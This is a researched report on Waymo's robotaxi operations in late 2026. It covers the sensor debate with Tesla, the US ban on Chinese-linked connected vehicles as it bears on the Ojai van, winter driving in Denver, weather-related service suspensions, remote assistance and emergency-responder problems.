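Waymo has not explained in detail how the software weighs the map against the sensors when they disagree, or how quickly a typical update reaches every car. The car should be able to handle a visible row of cones fairly easily. A change that the sensors cannot detect, such as new lane markings under snow, is more dangerous because the car can rely only on the outdated map and the movements of other vehicles.

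### The dispute with Tesla over lidar and maps

Tesla relies on cameras instead of lidar and favors a single end-to-end network over Waymo's three main parts. Supporters of this approach argue that because people drive mainly by sight, cameras capture enough information and better AI can learn to use it. Leaving out lidar makes each car cheaper, and skipping detailed maps would remove a step from every new launch.

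Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, has said the company used to build its system from separate parts because they were easier to debug, but found it hard to turn human values into code. Tesla and the British company Wayve both expect a simple network with enough data and computing power to do better eventually, as has happened in other areas of AI. Wayve also argues its network adapts more easily to new cities.

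Waymo bases its reply partly on its own experiments. Srikanth Thirumalai, who oversees its onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that visibility was far better when the models used all three sensors than when Waymo removed one or more. "The AI can only make sense of what it sees," he said. Axios published no figures from those experiments.

Waymo has also tried a design closer to Tesla's with EMMA, a research model built on Gemini that turned camera images directly into driving plans. According to Understanding AI, EMMA handled complex scenes well, but Waymo's researchers found that it was poor at spatial reasoning and expensive to run. These findings concern one early prototype and do not show that Tesla's current system has the same problems or that the problems are impossible to fix.

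The strongest evidence for Waymo's approach is that it has worked for more than 200 million driverless miles. But those miles cannot show that lidar is necessary, because Waymo never ran a camera-only driverless fleet for comparison. Waymo also has a commercial interest in defending its approach because, as Axios points out, a safety standard based on long testing and large amounts of driving data favors the company that already has both.

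Lidar has become much cheaper over the past five years, which weakens one of the main arguments for leaving it out. Waymo still appears to find lidar useful, since it removed 16 cameras in the sixth generation but only one lidar.

Waymo and Wayve are closer on AI than on sensors. Both train their systems end to end, and Wayve's design includes a "safety expert sub-system" that may do some of the same work as Waymo's encoder. Understanding AI argues that Waymo could remove its encoder if it proved unnecessary, leaving a system much like those of its rivals. That would be a significant change, because lidar and radar data enter the model through the encoder.

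Current evidence favors Waymo's approach for carrying passengers today, but Tesla may still be right about what better AI will make possible. Comparing the crash rates of camera-only and lidar-equipped driverless fleets on similar roads would test the two approaches much better than either company's arguments do.

### The Ojai and the rule on Chinese technology

The Ojai's Chinese origin creates a legal problem that the I-PACE and IONIQ 5 do not appear to share. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued a rule on connected vehicles, which exchange data with outside networks. The government worries that a hostile state could control these vehicles remotely or use them to collect data. The rule covers technology from companies that China or Russia owns, controls or directs.

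Starting with model year 2027, the rule restricts software that connects or drives a vehicle. DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026) explains that software finished before 17 March 2026 is exempt if no company under Chinese or Russian control has changed it since. The limits on connectivity hardware mostly start with model year 2030. At least 60 days before the first import or sale, importers and manufacturers whose vehicles contain covered software must certify that they have checked their suppliers.

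Chinese-controlled manufacturers face wider limits and cannot sell completed connected vehicles in the United States or use them to run commercial driverless services there, according to Akin Gump's *Congress Introduces Legislation to Bolster Connected Vehicle Regulatory Regime* (2026). So it matters whether the vehicle Zeekr ships is already a connected vehicle, and who counts as the manufacturer of the finished Ojai.

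Waymo says it complies because Zeekr supplies only the basic vehicle, and Waymo installs its own driving and connectivity technology in Arizona. This reading is plausible if the van cannot communicate with outside networks when it arrives, but Axios does not report any Commerce ruling on the Ojai.

In June, Commerce refused to authorize Polestar to sell new vehicles, even though the company, which is also linked to Geely, builds one of its models in South Carolina (Popa, 2026, *Trump administration bars Polestar from selling new EVs in the US*). American assembly alone was therefore not enough for approval. Waymo's case differs because Polestar sells cars under its own brand, while Waymo is an American company that buys a base vehicle and adds its own technology.

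The rule's general exemptions would probably not help Waymo. They cover limited uses such as testing, research and short periods on public roads, while a robotaxi service needs its cars on the road every day. Commerce amended the exemptions on 18 June, and Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) says the department narrowed the temporary exemption for public roads to testing.

A bill in Congress would be a more serious threat. Senators Bernie Moreno and Elissa Slotkin introduced the Connected Vehicle Security Act in April 2026, and an identical House bill followed in May. Waymo can argue that the existing rule allows the Ojai because its software and connectivity equipment are American. The bill would also restrict vehicles based on where companies design or build them, so that argument would no longer be enough.

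The bill's scope has been controversial. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 22 July. CNA's *US Senate panel approves Bill cracking down on the sale of Chinese* (2026) reported that it could also keep Mercedes-Benz from selling cars in the United States. The committee's chair, Ted Cruz, warned that the bill needed substantial changes before it could become law (Li, 2026, *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*). In September, a group representing most major carmakers, including Hyundai, urged Congress to pass a permanent ban before the end of the year, according to AsiaOne's *Automakers urge Congress to quickly pass law banning Chinese cars* (2026).

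By early December, the House and Senate sponsors had reached what they called a deal in principle. The bill would ban the import, manufacture and sale of connected vehicles linked to China, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026). The latest House version would apply to vehicles from 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026). The ban would last 15 years unless Commerce extended it, and each violation would carry a fine of at least $1.5 million.

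As of 5 December the bill was not law. The House could consider it in the week of 7 December under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The Senate and the president would also have to approve it. Stumpf notes in *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042* that the president has invited Chinese carmakers to build cars in America, so he might not sign it.

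If the bill passes in its current form, Waymo would probably have to stop importing the Ojai's base vehicle. It might be able to keep driving the vans already in service, since the main bans cover making, importing and selling vehicles. It is less clear whether Waymo could finish the other vans it has already imported, because regulators could treat the work in Arizona as manufacturing. Many vans could be affected. Carscoops' *Google's Waymo Is Paying 127.5% Tariffs To Fill Its Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) cited a count of more than 3,200 imported since 2024, most of them not yet in service in August.

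Waymo told Axios that it supported the bill's broader aims and intended to comply with its protections. It could send future Zeekr vehicles to robotaxi services abroad and use the Georgia-built Hyundai IONIQ 5 in the United States. But the Hyundai was still being tested in September, so a ban in January could leave Waymo relying on its existing Jaguars and Ojais until the Hyundai is ready.

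## Snow, ice and storms: the Denver test

Waymo is also counting on the Ojai van for winter. Denver gets an average of 57 inches of snow a year, according to The Denver Gazette's *Waymo’s driverless cars will face big test in Denver*. TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* gives 56 inches for the city and 47 for its airport, compared with under five in Nashville, the coldest city Waymo had served until then. Waymo had therefore opened in eleven cities without facing a very snowy winter in any of them.

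### What snow does to a driving system

In falling snow, some of a lidar's laser light bounces off flakes close to the car, which puts false points in the 3D picture, and less light reaches the vehicle ahead. Software can remove many of these points because flakes are small, scattered and in a different place a moment later. The car may brake for nothing if the software removes too few points, but removing too many could make it miss a distant cyclist.

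Snowflakes appear as specks and streaks in camera images, and heavy snow can make a white van hard to distinguish from the street behind it. Radar works better in snow because its longer waves get past most flakes.

Frances Zhu, who researches autonomous systems at the Colorado School of Mines, told Westword that snow, ice and slush stuck to the sensor housings can also "blind or degrade performance". Denver gets large hail too. Morteza Lahijanian of the University of Colorado Boulder asked in The Denver Gazette how the roof sensors would handle it, since a heater cannot repair a cracked cover.

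When snow hides the lane markings, the stored map still shows where the lanes are, but following them may be a mistake. Drivers tend to stay in the ruts left by earlier traffic, and three painted lanes can turn into two. A car that kept exactly to its mapped lane could end up partly in another vehicle's path, so it also has to account for where other vehicles are going. Zhu said inconsistent plowing and partly covered roads are hard for these systems because the systems struggle to detect the curb edges and snowbanks that human drivers use as cues.

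Plows also push snow toward the curb, which narrows the street. Parked cars stick out further, and pedestrians may walk in the road if the sidewalk is blocked. Curbside snow matters more for a robotaxi than for most cars because a robotaxi stops at the curb all day. In March 2026 Waymo spokesperson Sandy Karp told Westword that the company was still working on pickup and drop-off locations around snowbanks, charging in freezing temperatures, and fitting its operations around road maintenance and closures.

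### Stopping on snow and ice

Better sensors cannot restore the grip that tires lose on snow. On a level road, the shortest distance in which a car can brake to a stop is roughly

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is the car's speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 meters per second squared), and μ is the coefficient of friction, which measures how well the tires grip the road. The formula sets the car's energy of motion, ½mv², equal to the energy that friction can remove over the distance, μmgd. The mass m cancels out, so a heavy electric van needs no more room than a small car with equally good grip.

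On a dry road, an Ojai traveling at 30 miles an hour, or 13.4 meters per second, would need about 13 meters to brake to a stop, based on the calculation 13.4² / (2 × 0.7 × 9.81). The friction value of 0.7 is a round, illustrative number, and real values vary a good deal with the temperature, the tires and how much traffic has polished the surface.

| Surface | Assumed μ | Braking distance from 30 mph | Speed at which the van could stop in 13 meters |
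|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0.7 | 13 meters | 30 mph |
| Packed snow | 0.2 | 46 meters | 16 mph |
| Ice | 0.1 | 92 meters | 11 mph |

These distances don't include how far the van travels before the brakes go on. A computer can react faster than a person, but this helps much less on ice. If a human driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and the software takes half a second, the software stops the van in about 40% less distance on the dry road but only 12% less on ice. Slowing down in advance helps much more, because halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter.

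The van also has to brake more gently. With these numbers, packed snow allows a deceleration of at most 2 meters per second squared, which is less than many drivers use at an ordinary red light. The tires use the same grip for braking and steering, so a van that brakes as hard as it can on ice may not be able to steer around anything. Left turns across traffic are also harder, because the van takes longer to pull away and clear the oncoming lane, and the oncoming driver is less able to slow down for it.

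### What Waymo does about it

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver*, published in October 2025, describes most of the company's approach. Heating elements and an automatic cleaning system are meant to keep the sensors clear so the car does not have to pull over. Waymo's Chris Bonelli told Chuang in August 2026 that the Ojai was "designed for snow" and that many of its sensor pods can clean themselves. Westword reports that Waymo added new radar algorithms to the sixth generation to track objects in rain and snow, and redesigned its lidar for longer range in bad weather.

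Waymo says its software can tell snow, slush and ice from normal road surface. When the software detects less traction, it changes the car's speed, acceleration and braking, which is the right response given the distances above. But the car has to detect the slippery patch first, and Zhu told Westword that black ice is "nearly invisible even to advanced sensors". Waymo's post mentions what the car "feels" as well as what it sees, which probably means the software also detects when the wheels start to slip. This method can detect black ice only once the car is on it.

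Waymo calls each car a mobile weather station that shares its data with the rest of the fleet in the city, so the cars can warn one another. Curtis Walker, who studies weather and transportation at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Boulder, made a similar point to The Denver Gazette, noting that Denver's official weather station is at the airport, far out on the plains, so its readings may not match conditions on a particular street downtown. Sharing data is less useful when the fleet is small. In August, Waymo had what Bonelli called a "couple dozen" cars in Denver to cover about 50 square miles. Even with all of them out at once, that is about one car for every two square miles, so a patch of meltwater could freeze at dusk long before a Waymo crossed it. Waymo plans to have hundreds of Ojais in Colorado, which would help.

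Waymo uses closed courses and simulation for conditions it rarely meets on the road. On a closed course, it can make a car lose traction on ice without endangering anyone. In simulation, it can rerun storms all year, including the exceptional snow that fell on New Orleans in early 2025. The simulator has to reproduce the road's grip as well as its appearance, so engineers still need measurements from real ice to predict how far a van will slide.

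### How much snow driving stands behind the system

In the October 2025 post, Waymo wrote that over several years it had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in varied snowy conditions in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada.

That is useful for training the software and finding faults, but it is very little for measuring safety. Waymo had driven over 100 million driverless miles, according to the same post, so the snow driving equaled at most 0.1% of that. As with the test miles in a single city, a clean record over such a short distance would not show that Waymo drives better than people, even if people crash several times as often in snow as they do otherwise.

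The miles also appear to come from supervised driving. In July 2025 David Margines, Waymo's director of product management, told officials in Boston that the company had "not yet validated" its system for fully driverless operations in snow, according to The Denver Gazette. A specialist may have been able to take over on the stretches that would have been most informative.

Waymo has almost certainly driven many more snowy miles since then. The following winter it tested in Detroit, Philadelphia, New York and Washington, and Karp also mentioned snowstorms in Minneapolis. There is no known updated total, and no known announcement that Waymo has completed the validation Margines said was missing.

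### Denver's missing winter

Denver was supposed to provide some of that experience. Waymo (2025) announced its arrival on 2 September, before the snow season, with a mixed fleet of Jaguars and the Zeekr van it later named the Ojai. Denver then had its hottest, driest winter in nearly a century, according to Westword, and the dozen cars testing there drove in hardly any snow or ice. If Westword is right that the Ojais appeared months after the Jaguars, the vans that now carry the public drove in even less.

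Waymo said the lack of snow in Denver did not matter much. *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* (Fish, 2026), a report for the television station Denver7, quotes the company as saying that what one vehicle learns "benefits the entire fleet". This repeats the general driver argument, which is fairly convincing for snow. Flakes produce the same lidar returns in Minneapolis as in Denver, and packed snow is about as slippery.

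In Denver, the sun often melts snow during the day and the water refreezes at night, so a street can be wet at five o'clock and icy at eight. Waymo would also need to learn which side streets the city plows, where snowbanks build up, and which pickup spots they block. It could have learned much of this with specialists in a single normal winter, but it removed them in July. The next winter will be the first normal one for both its Denver fleet and its passengers.

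Waymo had planned to open to the public in Denver "early in 2026", but Westword found in March that the company had no estimated date. The dry winter could explain part of the delay, but the introduction of a new vehicle could explain it equally well, and Waymo did not give the winter as a reason.

### The service in Denver so far

At launch, the service area ran from the junction of U.S. 36 and Interstate 25 in the north to the University of Denver in the south. Its jagged western edge touched parts of Sheridan Boulevard, and it reached Central Park in the east. It also seemed to include part of Glendale, a small city that Denver surrounds. Chuang called this most of Denver, which is generous, since the city covers about 153 square miles, roughly a third of them at the airport.

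The area left out the airport and the mountains, which makes the first winter easier. Walker told The Denver Gazette that people should not expect Waymo to drive skiers up Interstate 70 in a snowstorm anytime soon.

Detailed accounts from riders are scarce. Chuang rode in an Ojai at a press event on 18 August and found the trip smooth but slow, because the van kept to the speed limit and stopped fully at every stop sign. Paterson (2026), in *Waymo has arrived in Denver*, reported on a ride for the public radio station KUNC on 25 September. Both rides took place before October, when Denver usually gets its first snow. Fish had found that some people in the city were hesitant to take a driverless taxi in wintry weather.

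As of early December, no known report described how Waymo handled Denver's first snowfalls of autumn 2026. It may have kept driving, taken some cars off the road, put specialists back in them or paused the service. Local media would probably have covered a robotaxi blocking a snowy street, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing dramatic happened. If so, the reason may be that Waymo had parked its cars or that little snow had fallen.

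Waymo's statements do not make clear whether it intended to operate in snow. When the public service opened, the company did not say whether the cars would drive in snow, according to TNW. Bonelli had told Chuang two weeks earlier that the Ojai was an all-weather vehicle tested in snow, but testing with a specialist on board is different from approval to carry passengers without one. Waymo's Safety Board can exclude certain weather conditions when it approves a release, and the company has not disclosed whether it did so for snow in Denver.

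### When Waymo suspends service, and who decides

Waymo has designed each car to come to a safe stop on its own if the weather becomes too difficult. TNW reports that the company compared this to a motorcyclist sheltering under an overpass. Stopping works well for one car on a quiet road, but less well when the same weather stops many cars at once, as in San Francisco in 2023, when several Waymos pulled over in heavy fog and held up traffic.

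Waymo can also suspend service in part or all of a city. It makes this decision itself, using forecasts, official warnings and reports from its cars. Most suspensions since late 2025 have involved floods.

| Date | Place | What led to the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Christmas 2025 | San Francisco | A National Weather Service flash flood warning |
| Late April 2026 | San Antonio | Floodwater swept an empty Waymo into a creek |
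| May 2026 | Atlanta and other cities | Waymos drove onto flooded roads |
| 18 November 2026 | Bay Area | Heavy rain and flooding, after cars had stopped in traffic |
| 23 November 2026 | Bay Area | Forecasts of storms and unusually high tides |

KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reported that at Christmas, Waymo told customers in its app that it had paused service because of the flash flood warning. The spring suspensions came in response to incidents in San Antonio and Atlanta, which Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* described. Waymo had already recalled 3,791 vehicles over flooded roads when a car got stuck in Atlanta on 20 May. By 25 May it had suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

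City officials can put pressure on Waymo. During a blackout in San Francisco a few days before Christmas 2025, Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the company's chief executive to take the cars off the streets. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas* reported that Jeffrey Tumlin, the former head of the city's transportation agency, wants a more formal approach, in which regulators ask how many autonomous vehicles are reasonable for a given place, hour and weather.

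Carmakers have less freedom in the European Union. According to TNW, regulatory approval there covers the weather in which an automated vehicle may drive, and the vehicle must bring itself to a safe condition when it reaches that limit. Waymo will face these rules in Munich, which also has snowy winters and where it wants to start a service in late 2027.

### The Bay Area storms of November 2026

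A storm flooded parts of San Francisco on the morning of Wednesday 18 November. At about 10:20, a Waymo stopped on Oak Street in front of water spouting from manhole covers. It blocked one of the few passable lanes and made the traffic jam worse, according to *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026). The person who filmed it complained that the car was in the shallowest lane. Several Waymos had apparently stalled on the street that morning. *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026), an entry in a register of robot incidents, lists another disabled car at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street.

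At about the same time, a passenger named Edward Frazer posted that he had spent an hour and a half trying to get from North Beach to Mission Bay, about three miles. His car had pulled over more than ten times, and he could no longer reach Waymo's support staff. Frazer had taken about 500 Waymo rides and called this one by far the worst.

Waymo suspended service throughout San Francisco, the Peninsula and the South Bay shortly after 11. Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026) reported Waymo's statement that it had tracked the storm for hours and reduced operations before stopping them. The company was also consulting city emergency managers about when to resume. Waymo had seen the storm coming but still left enough cars on the road to block traffic, and it fully suspended service at least 40 minutes after the car stopped on Oak Street.

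The flooding stranded human drivers too. Firefighters rescued two people from their cars that morning, and the water reportedly reached about three feet in part of the Mission District. Unlike the cars in San Antonio and Atlanta, the Waymo on Oak Street stopped before the deepest water. That is much better for a passenger, and software changes since the spring may partly explain it. But a human driver in that position could have seen other cars getting through and followed them along the shallow lane.

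Waymo acted much earlier the following week. On Sunday 22 November it announced that it would pause its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on Monday, citing forecasts of severe storms, public safety advisories and king tides, the highest tides of the year (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). The headline *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026) suggests that the city had asked for the pause. Waymo said it had acted "proactively", and Lurie thanked the company for "their decision". These accounts could both be true if the city advised a pause and Waymo made the choice. Neither indicates that the city ordered it.

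Waymo's Monday closure was more cautious than Mayor Lurie's advice. City officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, but Lurie also advised residents to use Monday for errands and holiday trips, before conditions got worse. The tides were due to peak on Tuesday and Wednesday. No report of when the service resumed had been found by early December.

### Precaution or dependable service

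After what happened on 18 November, Waymo was sensible to stop early on the 23rd. This kept passengers out of floodwater and kept stalled robotaxis out of the way of fire engines. It also shows that Waymo still stops driving in some severe weather, even in its longest-running big-city market after Phoenix.

Floods are a poor guide to how the cars will drive in snow. The depth of floodwater can be hard to judge, while snow is usually easier to see, and forecasters can often warn a city of it a day or two ahead. In Denver, Waymo could scale back service in stages, for example by keeping the vans on plowed main roads. But snow lasts longer than floodwater. A shaded side street in Denver can stay icy for days, while San Francisco's streets can drain in hours. If Waymo closed for two days after each of ten storms a year, Denver would lose 20 days of service.

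Waymo opened its October 2025 post by arguing that riders need reliable transportation most in winter. Later in the post, it said it would set guidelines for when its cars operate, depending on local conditions, so it did not promise to drive in every storm. An occasional closure in a blizzard, when officials are telling everybody to stay home, would be consistent with both statements, but closing for every few inches of snow would be inconsistent with the first.

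Suspending service can also reduce safety, because some people who cannot get a Waymo will drive themselves on the same ice. Whether that makes the streets more dangerous depends on how well the Ojai drives in snow compared with a person, and Waymo has driven too few miles in snow to tell. For now the effect is small, since a couple dozen vans carry a tiny share of Denver's traffic. It would grow with a fleet of hundreds, especially if some residents gave up their own cars and had no other way to get to work after a storm.

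## What happens when a driverless car needs help

When a driverless Waymo comes to a snowbank or a flooded street, its software can send a question to a worker in an office, who looks through the car's cameras and replies with advice. Waymo calls this remote assistance. Most of the public detail about it comes from McNamara (2026), a 17 February letter from Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, answering questions from Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat.

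### One request from start to finish

McNamara pointed Markey to a video of a Waymo that needed a way back onto the road. A remote worker suggested a route, but the software had detected a cyclist about to cross it, so the car waited. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room. The worker then proposed rejoining the road, and the car did so.

A request like this starts when the software cannot interpret a situation with confidence. Waymo also has the software send requests as an extra check in some cases where the car could safely continue. Each request goes to an available worker certified for that kind of question. The worker sees live and recorded camera views and a 3D map built from sensor data, according to techyes. The question may be as trivial as whether the cabin is clean, or it may call for a path around an obstacle.

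The software keeps driving while it waits, and McNamara wrote that it resolves the "vast majority" of requests before anyone answers. If advice arrives in time, the software compares it with current sensor data and can accept, delay or reject it. The exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the worker then returns to a common pool.

If advice doesn't free the car, Waymo's remote staff can arrange a tow, or a roadside crew or police officer can move it by hand. Over the 4 July weekend, several Waymos ran out of charge while idling in traffic and held up other drivers for hours before tow trucks removed them, according to ZURB's *NHTSA to robotaxi makers*. McNamara gave no figures for how many roadside crews Waymo has or how quickly they arrive.

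Remote workers cannot steer, brake or accelerate a Waymo in traffic. But if a car has stopped partly in a lane of a high-speed road, a specially trained worker can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, with the wheels at a fixed angle. As of February, Waymo had done this only in training.

### The people who answer

In February, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any one time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one worker for every 43 cars. About half of them work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed the Philippine staff at a Senate hearing on 4 February, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

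The most senior workers, all in the United States, form the Event Response Team. They deal with crashes, talk to police and passengers, arrange towing and collect data for regulators. After a crash, the car should pull over whether or not a worker has confirmed the collision.

At 400,000 rides a week, each worker on duty covered about 34 rides an hour, so the workers could not have been steering the cars much of the time. But the ratio is a poor guide to how often the cars need advice. If every answer took 30 seconds and nobody paused, 70 workers could handle 8,400 requests an hour, or three to four per ride. The real rate is presumably well below that. McNamara wrote that requests per mile had fallen, but he withheld the number as a trade secret.

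The fleet has since grown. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that a November recall covered 4,488 vehicles. At that size, 70 workers would be one for every 64 cars. Waymo may have hired more people, but no newer figure was available by early December.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) covers seven companies, all of which refused to disclose how often their workers help the cars. Waymo was the only one with workers overseas, and the only one where a substantial share of workers had no US driver's license. McNamara answered that the Philippine workers hold local licenses, have clean driving records and train on local road rules. They must also pass a test for each type of request, and Waymo suspends their certification immediately if they make a mistake.

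A US license would be a modest safeguard because it shows only that someone once passed a general exam. Regular tests on the actual task probably protect better, but outsiders cannot see the results.

### How much the delay matters

A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a US office, and 250 milliseconds between a car and the Philippines. Markey's staff called the overseas delay a serious risk and cited research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous.

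Remote workers advise the car rather than drive it, so the time they take to read and think matters more than the signal delay. If they were driving, a delay of 250 milliseconds would be a strong objection, because a car at 30 miles an hour travels about 3.4 meters in that time, far enough to hit someone. But if a worker takes five seconds to give advice, a cyclist at 12 miles an hour covers about 27 meters in the meantime. A suggestion can therefore be out of date even if the worker is in the same city, and safety depends mainly on the software's check before it follows the advice.

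That check has failed at least once. Markey's staff cite a federal investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, which found that a Waymo relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended.

The case points to a weakness in Waymo's argument that its software can always reject bad advice. The software can check fairly well whether a path is physically clear, but it is less able to check a worker's interpretation of a scene, because uncertainty about the scene is often why it requested help.

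On 31 March, Markey (2026) asked federal regulators to investigate remote assistance. His office said he would soon introduce a bill setting standards for remote assistance workers' location and qualifications, and for signal delay.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, and videos showed Waymos stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

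Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that these requests came in a "concentrated spike" and created a backlog, and that some cars added to the congestion while they waited. Waymo did not disclose the number of requests, the number of cars that got stuck, or the length of the longest wait.

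A simple model shows how quickly such a system can jam. Say that N cars each drive for T minutes before they need an answer, and that the workers together can give C answers a minute. Once the workers are fully busy, the average time a car waits for each answer is

wait = N/C − T

A full cycle of driving and waiting takes N/C minutes, T of which the car spends driving. With 70 workers taking 30 seconds per answer, C is 140 answers per minute. If T is two minutes, the waits are as follows.

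| Cars asking for help | Wait for each answer |
|---|---|
| 350 | 30 seconds |
| 500 | 1.6 minutes |
| 1,000 | 5.1 minutes |

These numbers are invented, except for Waymo's February count of 70 workers, and the real workers also had other cities to cover. The example shows how waits grow as cars are added. There is hardly any queue up to about 350 cars, but doubling the number of cars from 500 to 1,000 more than triples the wait. A car that blocks an intersection for five minutes also obstructs other cars, which may then need help too.

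Two other problems probably made things worse. The power cut knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some cars may have struggled to send video or receive a reply. Waymo did not mention this in its account. Some robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a center that studies technology and law, noted that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if remote workers handle each car separately.

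Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right about the backlog, although Waymo had programmed the cars to request those confirmations.

Waymo eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began sending the whole fleet information about regional power cuts, so the cars could cross dark intersections "more decisively". It was also revising the confirmation rules, which dated from its early deployment, and it promised to plan better for emergencies with the city.

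Having the cars ask for help less often is an effective fix. In the model, 500 cars would cause no queue if they asked every four minutes instead of every two, but a human would have fewer chances to catch a mistake. The fix is also specific to dark traffic lights, and an earthquake or a hurricane would prompt other requests. It is unclear whether remote workers were overloaded when several Waymos stalled in San Francisco during the storm of November 2026.

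Denver, San Diego, Las Vegas and Tampa add more to this risk than their small fleets suggest, because the cities share a pool of workers. A disaster in Tampa could delay answers to cars in Denver.

### Police, firefighters and paramedics

Emergency crews need a Waymo to get out of the way when it detects a siren, obey an officer's hand signals even when they conflict with the traffic light, and stay out of streets closed off with cones or flares. If the car is still in the way, a responder can phone Waymo's remote staff. If the staff can't get the car to move, the responder may have to get in and drive it.

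Waymo trains police and fire departments to respond when a driverless car needs help. It had trained more than 25,000 responders by December 2025 and later put the number above 35,000, according to AI Directory.

*Waymo's robotaxis pass the first responder test* (Hawkins, 2024) reported that an independent evaluation had found the cars able to detect emergency vehicles and respond to traffic officers' hand signals. But a police leader in Austin complained that Waymos frequently ignore officers' hand signals, contrary to what Waymo had told emergency crews, according to AI Directory. City officials there also described a car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes, and said it had sometimes taken longer than that to reach Waymo's remote staff.

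These accounts can both be true, because a car may recognize a raised hand in a test and still behave badly at a crowded intersection. One of Waymo's November recalls concerned cars that stopped for an officer's signal but might not stay stopped. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the car may lose sight of the officer, or that the person waving it through a red light may not be an officer. Also in November, a Waymo tried to pass a highway patrol car that was deliberately slowing traffic on a California freeway.

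The phone line is the backup for such failures, so a two-minute wait for an answer can matter to a patient in an ambulance. California planned to require companies to answer responders' calls within 30 seconds from July 2026, and Nevada has a rule on 24-hour emergency contacts. After answering, the worker still has to understand the scene and find a way to move the car.

### NHTSA's warning of 8 July

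On the day Waymo announced its plans for the four cities, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which handles vehicle defects and recalls, published a letter to driverless car developers. In the letter, administrator Jonathan Morrison described "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other responders (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to recognize flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

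Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". Developers can more easily defend a failure in a freak event than one in a situation that occurs daily in every large city.

Morrison gave no dates or places and named no company. Silicon Canals, citing TechCrunch, reports that the letter went to every developer listed in NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) states outright that Waymo was Morrison's target. Waymo declined to comment. According to ZURB, TechCrunch had counted at least six cases in which responders had to take control of a Waymo and move it. One happened during the response to a mass shooting, and in another a Waymo blocked crews on their way to a gas explosion.

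Morrison told the companies to put their resources into fixing the problem immediately. Axios and other outlets reported that the companies had until the end of July to explain how, but in the letter Morrison wrote only that NHTSA would schedule meetings "by month's end" to hear their solutions. He set no standard that a car would have to meet, such as a maximum time to clear an ambulance's path. He noted that human drivers who obstruct responders can face fines or jail, but threatened the companies only with NHTSA's general enforcement powers. By 15 July the agency had not opened an investigation into the issue.

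No public account of the meetings or the companies' proposals had come to light by early December, though NHTSA may well have heard the proposals in private. NHTSA said in its announcement of the letter, *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, that it had started work on national performance standards for automated vehicles and its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017. A week later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the planned requirements would cover how the vehicles behave on the road.

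The November recall shows that at least part of the problem remained after July. It covered cars running software older than the 17 September release, and by then the public was already riding in all four new cities. Waymo had therefore removed its specialists there, who were best placed to obey a police officer, before it fixed a fault in how the cars responded to police.

### Whether the helpers make the cars less autonomous

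Koopman has argued for years that every robotaxi in effect has a remote driver. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), he adds that what matters is whether the car and the remote worker are acceptably safe together. Markey's staff similarly argue that if the cars often need advice, they still depend heavily on people, even if nobody steers them remotely. The staff also see it as a sign of dependence that several companies' cars pull over when they lose contact with their remote workers.

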